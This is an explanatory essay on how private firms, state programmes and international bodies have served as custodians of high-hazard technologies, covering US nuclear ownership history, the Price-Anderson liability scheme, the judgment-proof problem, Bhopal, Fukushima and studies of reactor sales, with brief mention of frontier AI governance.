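# Private Firms, State Programmes and International Bodies as Custodians of High-Hazard Technologies

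## What a custodian of a dangerous technology does

Some technologies can do more damage in a single accident than the organisation that runs them could pay for. The standard example is plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials from which a state could make a nuclear weapon. Stocks of dangerous viruses are another, and many researchers would now add frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The custodian of such a technology is the organisation that holds it and decides day to day what to do with it. Private firms, state programmes and international bodies have all served as custodians.

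Since 1945, governments have disagreed about which kind of custodian to trust, and AI has raised the question again in much the same terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The proposals it describes include a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb; an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world; and a research system modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund together.

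### What makes a technology high-hazard

A high-hazard technology is one whose worst accident or misuse would harm very many people outside the organisation that runs it. A reactor or a high-security virus laboratory can run for decades without hurting anyone outside the site, and then a single failure can outweigh the benefits of all those years. Because such failures are rare, a custodian with sloppy habits may go a whole career without one.

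Most of the harm from a dangerous technology falls on outsiders. In a deep mine, the people in danger are mainly the miners, who know the mine, can bargain over its conditions and can refuse to go down. People who live downwind of a reactor have no contract with its owner, and some may live in another country.

These technologies differ from ordinary dangerous ones mainly in how little anyone can learn by trial and error. Aircraft became safer because engineers studied a long series of crashes, each terrible but limited, and changed the design after each. Nobody can plan to learn that way from the worst reactor accident. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the American regulator's official history, reports that engineers in the 1950s were unsure how radiation changed the materials inside a reactor, how long steel would last under stress there, how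 water reacted with uranium, and how to keep radiation exposure down in a large accident. Officials licensed plants anyway, one case at a time. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired their panel of outside safety experts, told Congress in 1956 that with so little operating experience, deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

The category has no sharp boundary. An accident at a large chemical works can kill thousands of people nearby, but the chemical industry has had enough smaller accidents to learn a good deal from them.

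### Three kinds of custodian and five roles

A private firm is a company owned by investors, even if the state regulates it or buys from it. A state programme is an activity that a national government owns and directs, using its own staff or contractors. An international body is an organisation that several states set up by treaty or agreement, with its own organs.

The labels are cleaner than the institutions. Andrew Benson, the author of *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing, worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. His footnote on his employer explains that a subsidiary of Honeywell, the industrial company, manages and operates Sandia for the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. Is that a private custodian or a state one? The question has no good answer, because "who holds it" runs together at least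 five jobs:

- The **owner** has title to the plant or the material.
- The **operator** physically runs the plant, laboratory or system.
- The **regulator** sets safety rules for the operator and can penalise or stop it.
- The **inspector** looks at what the operator really does and reports on it, sometimes with no power to order anything.
- The **payer** compensates the people whom an accident harms.

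Sandia is a contractor-operated state facility: the state owns it and a company runs it. Other arrangements split the jobs differently.

| | Owner | Operator | Regulator | Inspector | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactor | Usually an electricity company | The same company or an affiliate | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The owner's insurer, then all reactor owners together, up to a cap |
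| US weapons plant | Federal government | A company under contract | Energy Department | Energy Department, with an outside board that advises | Federal government, which indemnifies the contractor |
| US naval reactor | Federal government | A Navy crew | A joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department | The same office | Federal government |
| European enrichment plant (Urenco, in the Netherlands) | A company whose shareholders are two states and two utilities | Its Dutch subsidiary | Dutch nuclear regulator | Dutch regulator for safety; Euratom and the IAEA for diversion to weapons | The operator's insurer up to a limit, then public funds |
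| Remaining smallpox stocks | American and Russian states | One state laboratory in each country | National authorities, with World Health Organization approval of research | National authorities and visiting World Health Organization teams | No dedicated fund; in practice the two states |

The federal government fills every column in the table's naval row and every column but operator in the weapons-plant row. A company operates the weapons plant and its staff handle the plutonium, so the plant is evidence about how companies behave as well as how states do. International bodies appear mostly as inspectors. The enrichment company comes nearest to joint ownership by several states, but even it is regulated by a national authority.

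The payer's column needs the most care, because the owner of a "private" reactor would pay only part of the cost of an accident. According to *Price-Anderson Act*, a briefing on the American law of that name, the first $500 million would come from insurance for the site. The owners of all 94 covered reactors would then contribute up to $158 million for each reactor, bringing the total to about $15.4 billion, or $16.1 billion with a surcharge. The industry is not liable for anything beyond that. The same law covers the Energy Department's contractors, and Congress has extended it to the end of 2065, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *Congress Gives 40 Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

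### One technology changes hands

In American atomic energy, the roles changed hands one at a time. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission became the sole owner of all fissionable material and of every plant that made it, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. A private person could hold some of the material with permission but could not own it.

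Congress allowed the Commission to hire companies to produce material in its facilities, provided that each contract required the company to file reports, accept frequent inspection and obey the Commission's safety and security rules. The Act kept private firms out of power generation, because it barred any licence for an activity that produced fissionable material along the way, and a uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium as it runs. Walker and Wellock call the result "a virtual Government monopoly".

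Eight years later Congress reversed course. Walker and Wellock find that forecasts showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity, and that officials acted because they feared Britain, or worse the Soviet Union, would get ahead in civilian nuclear power and take the prestige. None of the motives Walker and Wellock report was a judgement that companies would be safer custodians.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed a company to own and run a reactor on a licence of up to forty years. The company had to be equipped to meet the Atomic Energy Commission's safety standards and agree to share technical data with the Commission, and it could not be foreign-controlled. The United States kept title to the fuel "at all times", even in a private reactor. The company carried the liability, since each fuel licence required the holder to protect the government from any damages arising from the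 material. Congress softened this requirement in 1957 with the first Price-Anderson Act. The Commission remained the regulator, and its Inspection Division had to check licensees, contractors and the Commission's own employees. The Commission also built weapons and promoted the industry it regulated, a combination of roles that Congress ended in the 1970s by splitting the agency.

Companies did not rush to build power reactors. The Commission offered to do research for them in its laboratories and lend them fuel free for seven years, and by August 1955 five power companies or consortia had announced plans for plants. Democrats on the congressional committee for atomic energy thought this too slow. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore introduced a bill ordering the Commission to build six pilot plants itself, each of a different design. Congress narrowly defeated it,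 so the choice of private companies as custodians of American power reactors was closer than it looks in hindsight.

Private ownership of nuclear fuel came last. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said that a federal monopoly on ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry", and promised that the government would keep the necessary control. Consistent with that promise, Congress left the Commission's power to regulate the material undiminished in a closing section of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964). After a transition, private ownership of power-reactor fuel became compulsory in 1973.

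By then companies owned and ran the reactors and owned the fuel, but they had never acquired the regulator's role or the weapons. The 1954 Act made it a crime for anyone to make or possess an atomic weapon outside the government's programme, and the Commission could produce weapons only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the federal government is still the exclusive owner of plants that produce weapon-usable material, with exceptions for small research facilities, licensed plants and one enrichment corporation.

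### Seven tests

Titles and licences show who holds a technology, but not whether the holder is a good custodian. Seven questions are more useful for judging that, and they apply equally to companies, ministries and treaty organisations.

- *Does the custodian pay for harm?* One that could not pay for the damage it might cause is judgment-proof: the threat of a lawsuit deters it only up to the limit of what it owns.
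- *Does it resist pressure to cut safety?* Shareholders can apply that pressure, and so can a finance ministry or a general with a deadline.
- *Does it submit to a check?* The checker has to be someone the custodian can neither dismiss nor overrule. Regulatory capture, the condition of a regulator that serves the interests of those it regulates, can hollow out a check that looks sound on paper.
- *Does it report accidents?* Near misses matter most here, since they are the cheapest lessons on offer.
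- *Does it guard the material?* Thieves, spies and careless staff are all part of this, and what needs guarding may be a design or a computer file.
- *Does it stop when it should?* Stopping means giving up revenue, or a lead over a rival.
- *Does it answer to those it could harm?* Voters can remove a government and courts can bind a company, but neither helps much if the victims live across a border.

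The tests can conflict. Secrecy helps to guard material but also makes it easier to hide an accident. A state can always pay, so the cost may matter less to it than to a company.

### Why the record is hard to read

Major accidents are too rare for a count of them to show reliably which kind of custodian is safer. Suppose that two custodians each run reactors for 1,000 reactor-years (ten reactors for a century, say), and that the worse one has a major accident once in 1,000 reactor-years on average and the better one once in 5,000. If accidents occur independently, the worse custodian has a chance of e⁻¹, about 37 per cent, of having no major accident in that time, and the better one has a chance of e⁻⁰·², about 82 per cent. There is therefore a roughly 30 per cent chance that neither has a major accident, even though one is five times as dangerous as the other.

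Researchers get around this by counting small incidents. Benson did so for American power reactors and found that a 1 per cent longer operating-licence review was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reported incidents a month later on. He controlled for each reactor's technical features and age, and for economic and political conditions, but concedes that his data and methods cannot establish cause. His was an easy case because it covered one country and one industry, with standard rules for reporting. A comparison of power companies with weapons plants has none of those advantages, and it is far from certain that minor incidents track the risk of a catastrophe.

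The other problem is selection, which more data would not fix. State and private custodians did different work. Under the 1954 Act, the Commission could open a type of reactor to commercial licences only after finding that it had practical value for industry, while weapons work stayed with the state. Companies were selective too, and most utilities held back while the costs and hazards looked uncertain. If a state plant does work ten times as dangerous as a private plant's and is twice as good at preventing accidents, it will still have five times as many accidents.

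The comparison also favours private plants because the state ran reactors first, when the least was known about them, and private owners could use what its laboratories had learned. Some of the private plants' good record is therefore due to the earlier state programme. Secrecy biases the comparison in the state's favour, because weapons plants operated under classification rules and their accidents are more likely to be missing from any count.

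The history is still useful, but it is better suited to narrower comparisons, such as whether a custodian reported a known accident, or what changed when a new inspector arrived at the same plant. The same caution applies to AI. Hatz collects the objections of critics of the nuclear comparison, who point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, digital and hard to detect, that private developers play a leading role, and that there is no agreement on how large the risks are. She replies that much of what researchers take from nuclear history does not depend on a close likeness, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right for the roles and the tests, which would apply to any hazard. It does not hold for accident rates, which depend on the machinery, so reactor records cannot provide a rate for AI.

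## Who pays after a disaster

Liability is supposed to make firms careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. But a judgment-proof firm can pay no more than it owns, however much harm it causes.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to decisions about safety. Suppose a firm has assets A and might cause an accident that does harm H. It spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. Society does best when the firm picks the x that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

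x + p(x)·H

A firm that must pay for whatever it causes, and that cares only about its average costs, minimises something else:

x + p(x)·min(A, H)

Here min(A, H) is the smaller of A and H. The two expressions are the same if the firm could pay for the whole harm. Otherwise, the firm spends too little on care because it counts only the losses it would bear itself. In Shavell's model, care falls as the firm's assets fall, and a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

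Suppose a plant could do $100 billion of harm and its owner is worth $5 billion. For $20 million a year, the owner could run a safety system that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a reduction of 0.0005. This would save society 0.0005 × $100 billion, or $50 million a year, in expected harm. The owner can lose only what it is worth, so it would save 0.0005 × $5 billion, or $2.5 million a year, and would decline the system. It would need more than $40 billion in assets for its expected savings to exceed the system's cost.

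That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell shows that this gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a careful firm avoids liability. If a court would count the system as proper care, installing it would save the owner 0.001 × A a year, and an owner with more than $20 billion would install it. The owner with $5 billion would still refuse, because it would be spending $20 million to avoid an expected bill of $5 million.

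Limited assets also distort the decision to enter the business. The owner weighs the plant's profits against at most $5 million a year in expected liability, rather than the $100 million in expected harm, so it may build a plant that nobody should build. Safety rules do not solve this problem, because a firm that obeys every rule still pays nothing for the risk that remains.

Compulsory insurance might lead the owner to install the safety system. If the owner had to carry full cover at a fair price, its premium would be $100 million a year without the system and $50 million with it, so it would install the system. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the system is there and running. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the owner loses even its original $2.5 million incentive to install it. In Shavell's example, an insurer may be unable to tell how well a utility trains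 its reactor operators.

Lawmakers could instead require anyone entering the business to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a rule can improve decisions but may also exclude firms that should be allowed in. A firm might well have enough to cover the average cost of its accidents but far too little to cover the worst one.

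### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Insurers do not offer full liability cover for American power reactors. The Price-Anderson Act requires owners to buy as much as the market offers. *Price-Anderson Act* and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe the layers of cover as follows.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
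| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, equally | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 per cent more, about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above that | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors, but the scheme has 95 members because San Onofre Unit 1, a closed Californian reactor, still takes part. The extra member raises the industry's maximum slightly, to about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with the surcharge.

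The first layer is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident has used up the first, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full $158 million would take more than six years to collect. In return for the cap, owners take on all the liability for a reactor accident, including liability their suppliers might otherwise bear, and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release.

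For damages above the cap, victims depend on Congress's promise, described in U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, to "thoroughly review" the accident and do what is necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public". The Act does not specify where the money would come from.

The largest set of claims so far came from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the first layer of coverage at the time, and no accident has reached the second layer.

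The owner of Three Mile Island lost far more than its neighbours did. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the clean-up at $1 billion, and for years state regulators did not let the company recover that from its customers. A utility therefore has a strong reason to avoid a meltdown even without the threat of lawsuits. The incentive is limited for catastrophes, because the owner can lose no more than its total assets, and the reactor is one of them. Once the reactor is wrecked, the owner has less left to compensate everyone else.

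Under the second layer, the owner of the reactor that failed pays the same share as the owner of the best-run reactor in the country, a flaw that Dubin and Rothwell identified early. They modelled how soon a utility would install a package of safety improvements that the regulator had ordered after Three Mile Island without setting a deadline. With a retrospective payment of $5 million per reactor, the maximum at the time, the utility waited 3.8 years. Raising the payment to $105 million shortened the wait only to 3.4 years. When a utility that had installed the package also got 30 per cent off that larger payment, the wait fell to about six months. In the model, then, raising the payment had little effect unless the utility could reduce it by making its reactor safer. These results depend on assumed costs and on an assumed fall in the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 per cent.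 Congress has since raised the payment many times over and kept the shares equal.

Reactors below 100 megawatts are largely outside the scheme. The owner of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors designed by the company NuScale would need a single policy of at most $74 million and would owe no retrospective premiums. The federal government would cover further damage up to a total of $560 million.

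The Act limits the liability of companies that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites to $16.6 billion per accident within the United States, and the department indemnifies them for all of it. A contractor could therefore contaminate a county without paying the victims anything. Congress raised the limit for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis. The department can fine contractors for safety violations, though a non-profit's fines cannot exceed its management fee. Staff who knowingly break nuclear safety rules can face prosecution. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that the indemnity supports safe practice, costs the government little and has no adequate substitute. Without it, a contractor with modest assets might well refuse the work. But the indemnity itself seems unlikely to make anyone more careful, so any safety benefit must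 come from the conditions and penalties attached to it.

### What the cap is worth

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, since owners avoid the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated its size from what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They fitted a log-logistic distribution, which allows for rare and very large losses, to these figures and used it to calculate what cover above the cap would have cost. They estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

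Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment published under the same title, replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the later figure to between $2 million and $6 million. Four years later, in the magazine Regulation (2002), Anthony Heyes rejected both his own estimate and theirs. Both relied on insurers knowing the true odds of an accident and pricing them in, and he thought that no insurer did. There is good reason to believe him, since Dubin and Rothwell, in their 1987 paper, had used the premiums to estimate the chance of a serious release and got a figure at least thirty times the regulator's. They attributed the gap to high administrative costs, a more pessimistic view of the risk, or both.

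In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office combined engineers' estimates of how often a reactor might have a fatal accident with estimates of the damage, without using insurance premiums, and put the cost at about $600,000 per reactor per year. It calculated that even ten times that amount would add only 1 per cent to the cost of power from a new plant. But its published example does not produce the $600,000 figure. An accident that does $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years costs $15,000 a year on average, so either the office included other accidents it did not describe, or it made an error.

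Some defenders of the Act deny that there is any subsidy, because no accident has yet cost more than the cap. Heyes replies that if someone else pays for your car insurance, you are better off whether or not you crash. A cleverer defence on Econlib (2016), modelled on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, is that if neighbours could count on full compensation, too many people and businesses would settle near reactors, and an accident would do more damage. This is a reason to limit what victims receive but not what the owner pays, because the law could send the difference to the treasury.

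If accidents are as rare as the Budget Office assumed, the cap hardly affects an owner's incentives, and the plant in the earlier example, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, is far more dangerous than a real American reactor. If engineers have underestimated the risk by a factor of a thousand, the cap affects those incentives a great deal. Ralph Winter, an economist who testified in a Canadian court case about a similar cap, said that limited liability raises the risk of an accident but would not say by how much, and the evidence does not seem to show the size of the increase.

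### Bhopal and Fukushima

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian company in which Union Carbide, an American chemical manufacturer, held just over half the shares. The Indian government passed a law giving itself the sole right to represent the victims and sued Union Carbide in New York, where a judge ruled in 1986 that the case belonged in India. There the government claimed about $3.3 billion. In 1989 it settled for $470 million under an order of India's Supreme Court. The government later asked the Court to reopen the settlement and make the company pay more, but the Court refused in 2023.

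Union Carbide does not fit the simple model, because it was rich enough to pay the settlement and carry on. Its payment was limited because the parent company was legally separate from its subsidiary, the case moved from an American court to an Indian one, and the government had the power to settle on behalf of all the victims. A in the formula is therefore better read as the amount that victims can collect. An owner worth $100 billion that expects courts to reach only $5 billion of it has the same reason to refuse the safety system as an owner worth $5 billion. Shavell discusses holding parent companies liable for their subsidiaries as one remedy, and Bhopal shows that this remedy depends heavily on whether courts will apply it. The case cannot show that Union Carbide's managers took less care because they expected to pay little.

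Japan's 1961 law on nuclear compensation made a reactor's operator liable without limit and regardless of fault, but required it to hold only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for each site, about $1.5 billion at the 2011 exchange rate. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Damages to the public have passed $90 billion, according to press reports cited in *Price-Anderson Act*. TEPCO could not pay that much, so the state set up a fund in 2011 to advance the compensation money. In 2012 the fund put ¥1 trillion into the company and took a majority of the votes. TEPCO is to repay the advances from future earnings, and Japan's other nuclear utilities also contribute.

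So unlimited liability did not make TEPCO's payments unlimited. It did let victims claim compensation without proving that the company was at fault, and the state kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy partly to honour those claims, since its bondholders would have ranked ahead of the evacuees. Shareholders lost most of their investment, much as the model predicts, but lenders lost nothing. Protecting lenders is worrying because a bank that expects a rescue has little reason to ask whether a plant's sea walls are adequate before it lends.

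Shareholders also sued the managers. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, far more than they could raise, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies because prison is a penalty that does not depend on the defendant's wealth. However, Japanese courts acquitted the former executives who stood trial for negligence.

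### When the operator is a state

A government can tax, borrow and print money, so for most accidents it is not judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. But under sovereign immunity, people can sue it for damages only where it has consented. The United States gave general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but kept its immunity for decisions that involve policy judgement.

That exception decided the main lawsuit over nuclear testing. Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded bombs above ground in Nevada, and fallout drifted over towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. Residents who later developed cancer sued. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent and awarded damages in ten of the twenty-four representative cases. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because how to conduct the tests was a policy decision, and the government had not consented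 to be sued over such decisions.

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. It offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada and then developed one of a list of cancers, and $100,000 to uranium miners with certain lung diseases. Claimants had to show where they had been and what illness they had, but not that fallout had caused it, which no individual cancer patient could have proved. This made the scheme easier on claimants than a lawsuit. But it came about thirty years late, and Congress could let it lapse, as it did in June 2024 before reviving it in July 2025 with larger payments. People in New Mexico who had lived near the first atomic test became eligible only with that revival, eighty years after the test.

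The prospect of such payments may not have made the Commission more careful. If a ministry ran the $100 billion plant and the treasury would pay every victim in full, the state as a whole would gain from the $20 million safety system. But the minister would have to find the $20 million in this year's budget, while any compensation would come out of general taxation, probably under a different minister. The official who makes the decision may therefore have less at stake than a shareholder, who would at least lose the shares.

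### When the operator is an international body

International organisations are usually immune from national courts, to prevent host countries from using the courts to control them. The United Nations has this immunity under a 1946 convention, which also requires it to provide another way of settling private claims.

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, near a camp of United Nations peacekeepers from Nepal whose sewage had reached a river. About 10,000 people died and some 800,000 fell ill. Five thousand victims filed claims with the United Nations in 2011. It rejected them in 2013 as "not receivable", saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters, and the claims commission promised in its agreement with Haiti was never set up. The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the United Nations could not keep its immunity after failing to provide that alternative.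 The United States government asked the court to uphold the immunity. The trial judge did so, and the appeals court agreed in August 2016. That December the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised and proposed a $400 million programme to be funded mostly by voluntary contributions, but member states gave only a small part of the money.

The United Nations' policy ground for refusing the Haitian victims resembles the exception that defeated the Nevada families' claims. The Haitians were worse off in one respect, because the United Nations had no legislature that could vote them the money. It has little wealth of its own and depends on what its members choose to give.

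The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a state that launches an object into space liable, regardless of fault, for damage the object does on the ground. After a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada invoked the convention, claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million. Article XXII extends the rules to international organisations that accept them, as the European Space Agency has done. Such an organisation and those of its members that have joined the convention are jointly liable. A claimant must go to the organisation first, but can collect from those members if the organisation has not paid the agreed or determined compensation within six months. Only a state can bring a claim under the convention, so an injured person needs a government willing to take up the case.

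States can more easily agree to share compensation costs when the amounts are small. Under an international convention on nuclear damage, in force since 2015, member states contribute to one another's national compensation schemes after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that this would provide up to about $57 million extra for an accident in the United States, less than half of what one American reactor owner might have to contribute.

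### What liability can do for each custodian

Liability works for private firms when an accident is about the size of Three Mile Island, because a solvent owner and its insurers can cover the damage. For much larger accidents, raising the liability limit mainly changes who has a claim on a bankrupt company. Lawmakers can do more by charging owners in advance according to how safe they are, if that can be measured, and by regulating them directly. Shavell thought each remedy had flaws, so a combination would probably work best.

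A state is the better payer, but victims can rely on it only if the law already commits it to pay when the accident happens. Even then, the payments do little to deter officials, so inspectors, courts or voters have to press state programmes to take care. An international body needs a clause like Article XXII in its founding treaty, and members rich enough to cover the claims, because those members have strong reasons to refuse after an accident.

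## Profit, budgets and production pressure

Every custodian has to meet a budget. Savings on maintenance or training appear in the accounts at once, but the added danger may never become apparent. The temptation to make such cuts depends partly on who keeps the savings.

### When a contract cannot specify safety

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a company, using prisons as their main example. If a contract could spell out everything the government wanted, the choice would not matter, because the government could hold either manager to the same terms. But real contracts have gaps. A prison contract can set the number of meals, but it is hard to write down exactly when a guard may use force. The argument also applies to a licensed company, such as a reactor owner, with the regulator's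 rules in place of the contract.

In the model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e) in ways the contract does not forbid. He can also put effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after the improvement's own costs. With effort measured in dollars, society does best when he maximises

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and he keeps the savings. To get money for an improvement he has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. He therefore maximises

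c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

The damage b(e) is missing because it falls on the public. A public manager needs the government's approval for cuts and improvements alike, so the damage does count against his ideas, but he gets only part of any gain:

(λ/2)·[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the government needs this particular manager to carry out his ideas. If anyone else could carry them out just as well, λ is 0 and he has no reason to come up with any.

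Suppose that c(e) = 4√e and β(i) = 4√i, in millions of dollars, and that λ is ½, so the public manager gets a quarter of any gain. Suppose also that each dollar saved causes either 10 cents or 90 cents of damage.

| $ million | Best for society | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs cut, at 10 cents of damage per dollar | 7.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Costs cut, at 90 cents | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
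| Value of improvements, in both cases | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Net gain to society, at 10 cents | 7.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Net gain to society, at 90 cents | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

The private owner cuts $8 million regardless of the damage. The public manager avoids the harmful cuts but also passes up most of the harmless ones and makes half as much improvement. With these numbers, public ownership is better if each dollar saved causes more than about 63 cents of damage.

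Hart and colleagues show more generally that private ownership is better if cost-cutting does little damage, or if there is little room to cut costs and public managers have weak incentives. Public ownership is better if the damage nearly cancels the savings and either improvements matter little or public managers have almost as much reason to make them as private managers do. In the model, private provision is always cheaper, but its quality can be better or worse.

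On this basis they favoured private rubbish collection and public maximum-security prisons. They also favoured private weapons makers, because innovation matters a great deal in weapons and a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform. That argument applies better to the weapon than to the plant that makes it, because a buyer cannot check a plant's safety habits by test-firing its products.

The case for public ownership of a high-hazard technology looks even stronger because the model assumes that cost-cutting never does more damage than it saves. That assumption fails in the earlier example of the $100 billion plant, where the owner's cuts saved $20 million a year but added $50 million in expected harm.

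But this conclusion depends heavily on assumptions about the official who approves the cuts. In the model, he wants what is best for the public and can see how much damage each cut does, even if he could not prove it in court. A real minister can see the saving in his budget but not the added chance of disaster, which is also open to dispute. If he ignores that risk, the public manager has no reason to count b(e) either, and only the manager's weaker incentive to save money protects the public.

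The three economists admit that the prison evidence is thin. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though the prisons may have reported injuries differently. In New Jersey, the company Esmor won a contract to run an immigration detention centre, in part by budgeting for lower wages, and hired guards whose experience was in guarding warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Esmor had also broken explicit terms of the contract on training, and a better-written contract would not have fixed the immigration service's failure to do what it could to enforce them.

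Officials may also choose an owner for personal or political gain. In an extension of the model, a politician who takes bribes privatises too much, because a buyer will pay him for a profitable contract, while one who trades public jobs for votes privatises too little.

*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control over the assets and to softer budgets, meaning that the government is readier to cover an overspend. The original model attributed those weak incentives to public managers being easier to replace. Budget softness matters for safety because a public manager who expects a rescue has little reason to skimp on maintenance, while one with a fixed budget and a deadline may have plenty of reason to do so.

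### The sale of American reactors

American electricity reform provided a natural experiment on how profit affects nuclear safety. Until the late 1990s, utilities owned the country's power reactors, and regulators set most of the utilities' prices to cover costs plus a return on investment. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent producers, whose revenue depended on the market price of their power. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety, while others expected them to manage the plants better.

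Most of the sellers were also investor-owned, so the sales offer little evidence on how public and private ownership compare. The sales mainly changed how much an owner gained from saving a dollar or selling another hour of power. A regulated utility passed much of any gain on to its customers, while an independent producer kept it. If the model of Hart and colleagues applies here, the new owners should have cut costs more, and safety should have suffered wherever the regulator's rules had gaps.

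*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found no such decline. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at the sold reactors with the change over the same years at the others. For example, if yearly fires fell by three at the sold reactors and by one at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of two. The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) provides some support for that assumption, since a reactor's reliability before 1996 did not predict whether its owner would later sell it. Politics mattered more, with reactors in liberal states more likely to be sold.

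Hausman used four main measures of safety:

- initiating events, which are unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction
- fires
- the more serious enforcement actions by the regulator
- the radiation doses that workers received

All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but Hausman reports that the results held up under several methods of analysis. The sold plants also ran more, which on its own should have given them more chances for something to go wrong. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that their output rose by about 10 percentage points.

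Her explanation is that safer operation was also more profitable. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so when it stops, an owner selling into a market loses the day's revenue and saves little in running costs. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor and a price of $30 per megawatt-hour, the lost revenue is $720,000 a day, which gives the owner a strong financial reason to prevent breakdowns. She stresses that this incentive works only if a strict regulator can shut an unsafe plant, and that it may fail at a plant close to retirement, whose owner has little future revenue to protect.

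*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) re-examined the research on initiating events. After several problems with the data and methods were corrected, the effect of the sales was much smaller and less significant. It was insignificant in data from before 2008, and in data that included later years but left out 2008 and 2009. This weakens the claim that the sales improved safety, because half of them had taken place by 2001 and an effect of better management should have appeared well before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to the issues raised by Lei and Tsai in *Comment*.

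The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse. The critique mostly does not address Hausman's results on fires, enforcement and radiation doses. It seems safest to conclude that stronger profit incentives did no visible harm to day-to-day safety at plants under a strict regulator, although a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

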